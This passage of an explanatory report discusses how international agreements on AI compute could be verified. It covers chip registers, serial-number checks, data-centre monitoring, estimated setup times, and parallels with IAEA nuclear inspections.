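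Reporting a violation promptly doesn't prove that the reporter is innocent. A government that ordered a violation could protect itself by reporting the company that carried it out, and a report made just before an inspection looks more suspicious than one made months earlier. The company's employees can be especially useful because one of them may know who gave the order.

Every country with many AI chips also has to take part. Otherwise a company could rent chips in a country outside the agreement, where neither the provider nor the government would have any duty to report the rental.

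### How soon the checks could work

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long individual measures would take to set up. They rated the feasibility of all of these as high:

| Measure | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under a year |
| Counting chips and checking serial numbers in data centres | Under a year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre exits | Under two years |
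| Locating chips by timed replies | Two to four years |
| Tamper-evident chips | One to five years |

Most of the other methods they reviewed, including many that would show what chips are doing, needed years of research. They still thought countries with the political will could verify many agreements very soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors can count chips, check cables, and confirm that a data centre is switched off.

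Harack and colleagues are more cautious, judging that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They make the stricter assumptions that training spread over many small sites will work almost as well as training in one place, and that an agreement will have to cover computing by armies and intelligence agencies, which are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors look around freely. Under those conditions, inspectors can't make up for missing technology. They therefore want network devices that commit to all traffic, or security features in the chips themselves, and a jointly controlled data centre to run the checks. They think engineers might build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work, but Cankaya's taps and auditing rooms were still mostly designs in 2026.

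The two assessments are more compatible than they first appear, because governments could start counting chips well before they could account for what the chips do. A chip register alone would support a cap on ownership but not a ban on a particular kind of model, since a state could train that model on registered chips.

Nuclear inspection also begins with a declaration, which inspectors then check. The IAEA asks whether a state's declaration is "correct" and whether it is "complete", and Baker and colleagues started from this division. In their scheme, the accuracy check tests correctness, while the accounting and the search for hidden clusters test completeness. If the IAEA's evidence is ambiguous, it can recount all the material at a facility, which is slow and expensive. It generally leaves punishment to governments, mainly by reporting apparent violations to the UN Security Council.

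States have also gained from accepting these inspections. Harack and colleagues point out that the inspections made trade in civil nuclear technology easier, because sellers could be more confident that buyers would not use it for weapons. Checks on AI chips might similarly allow the United States to relax some of its export bans.

Nuclear inspectors have to visit often enough to catch a state before it can finish a weapon. AI inspectors could have very little time to catch an undeclared training run. If 200,000 unregistered chips can repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in under five days, a yearly count would probably not reveal that they were missing until after the run had finished.
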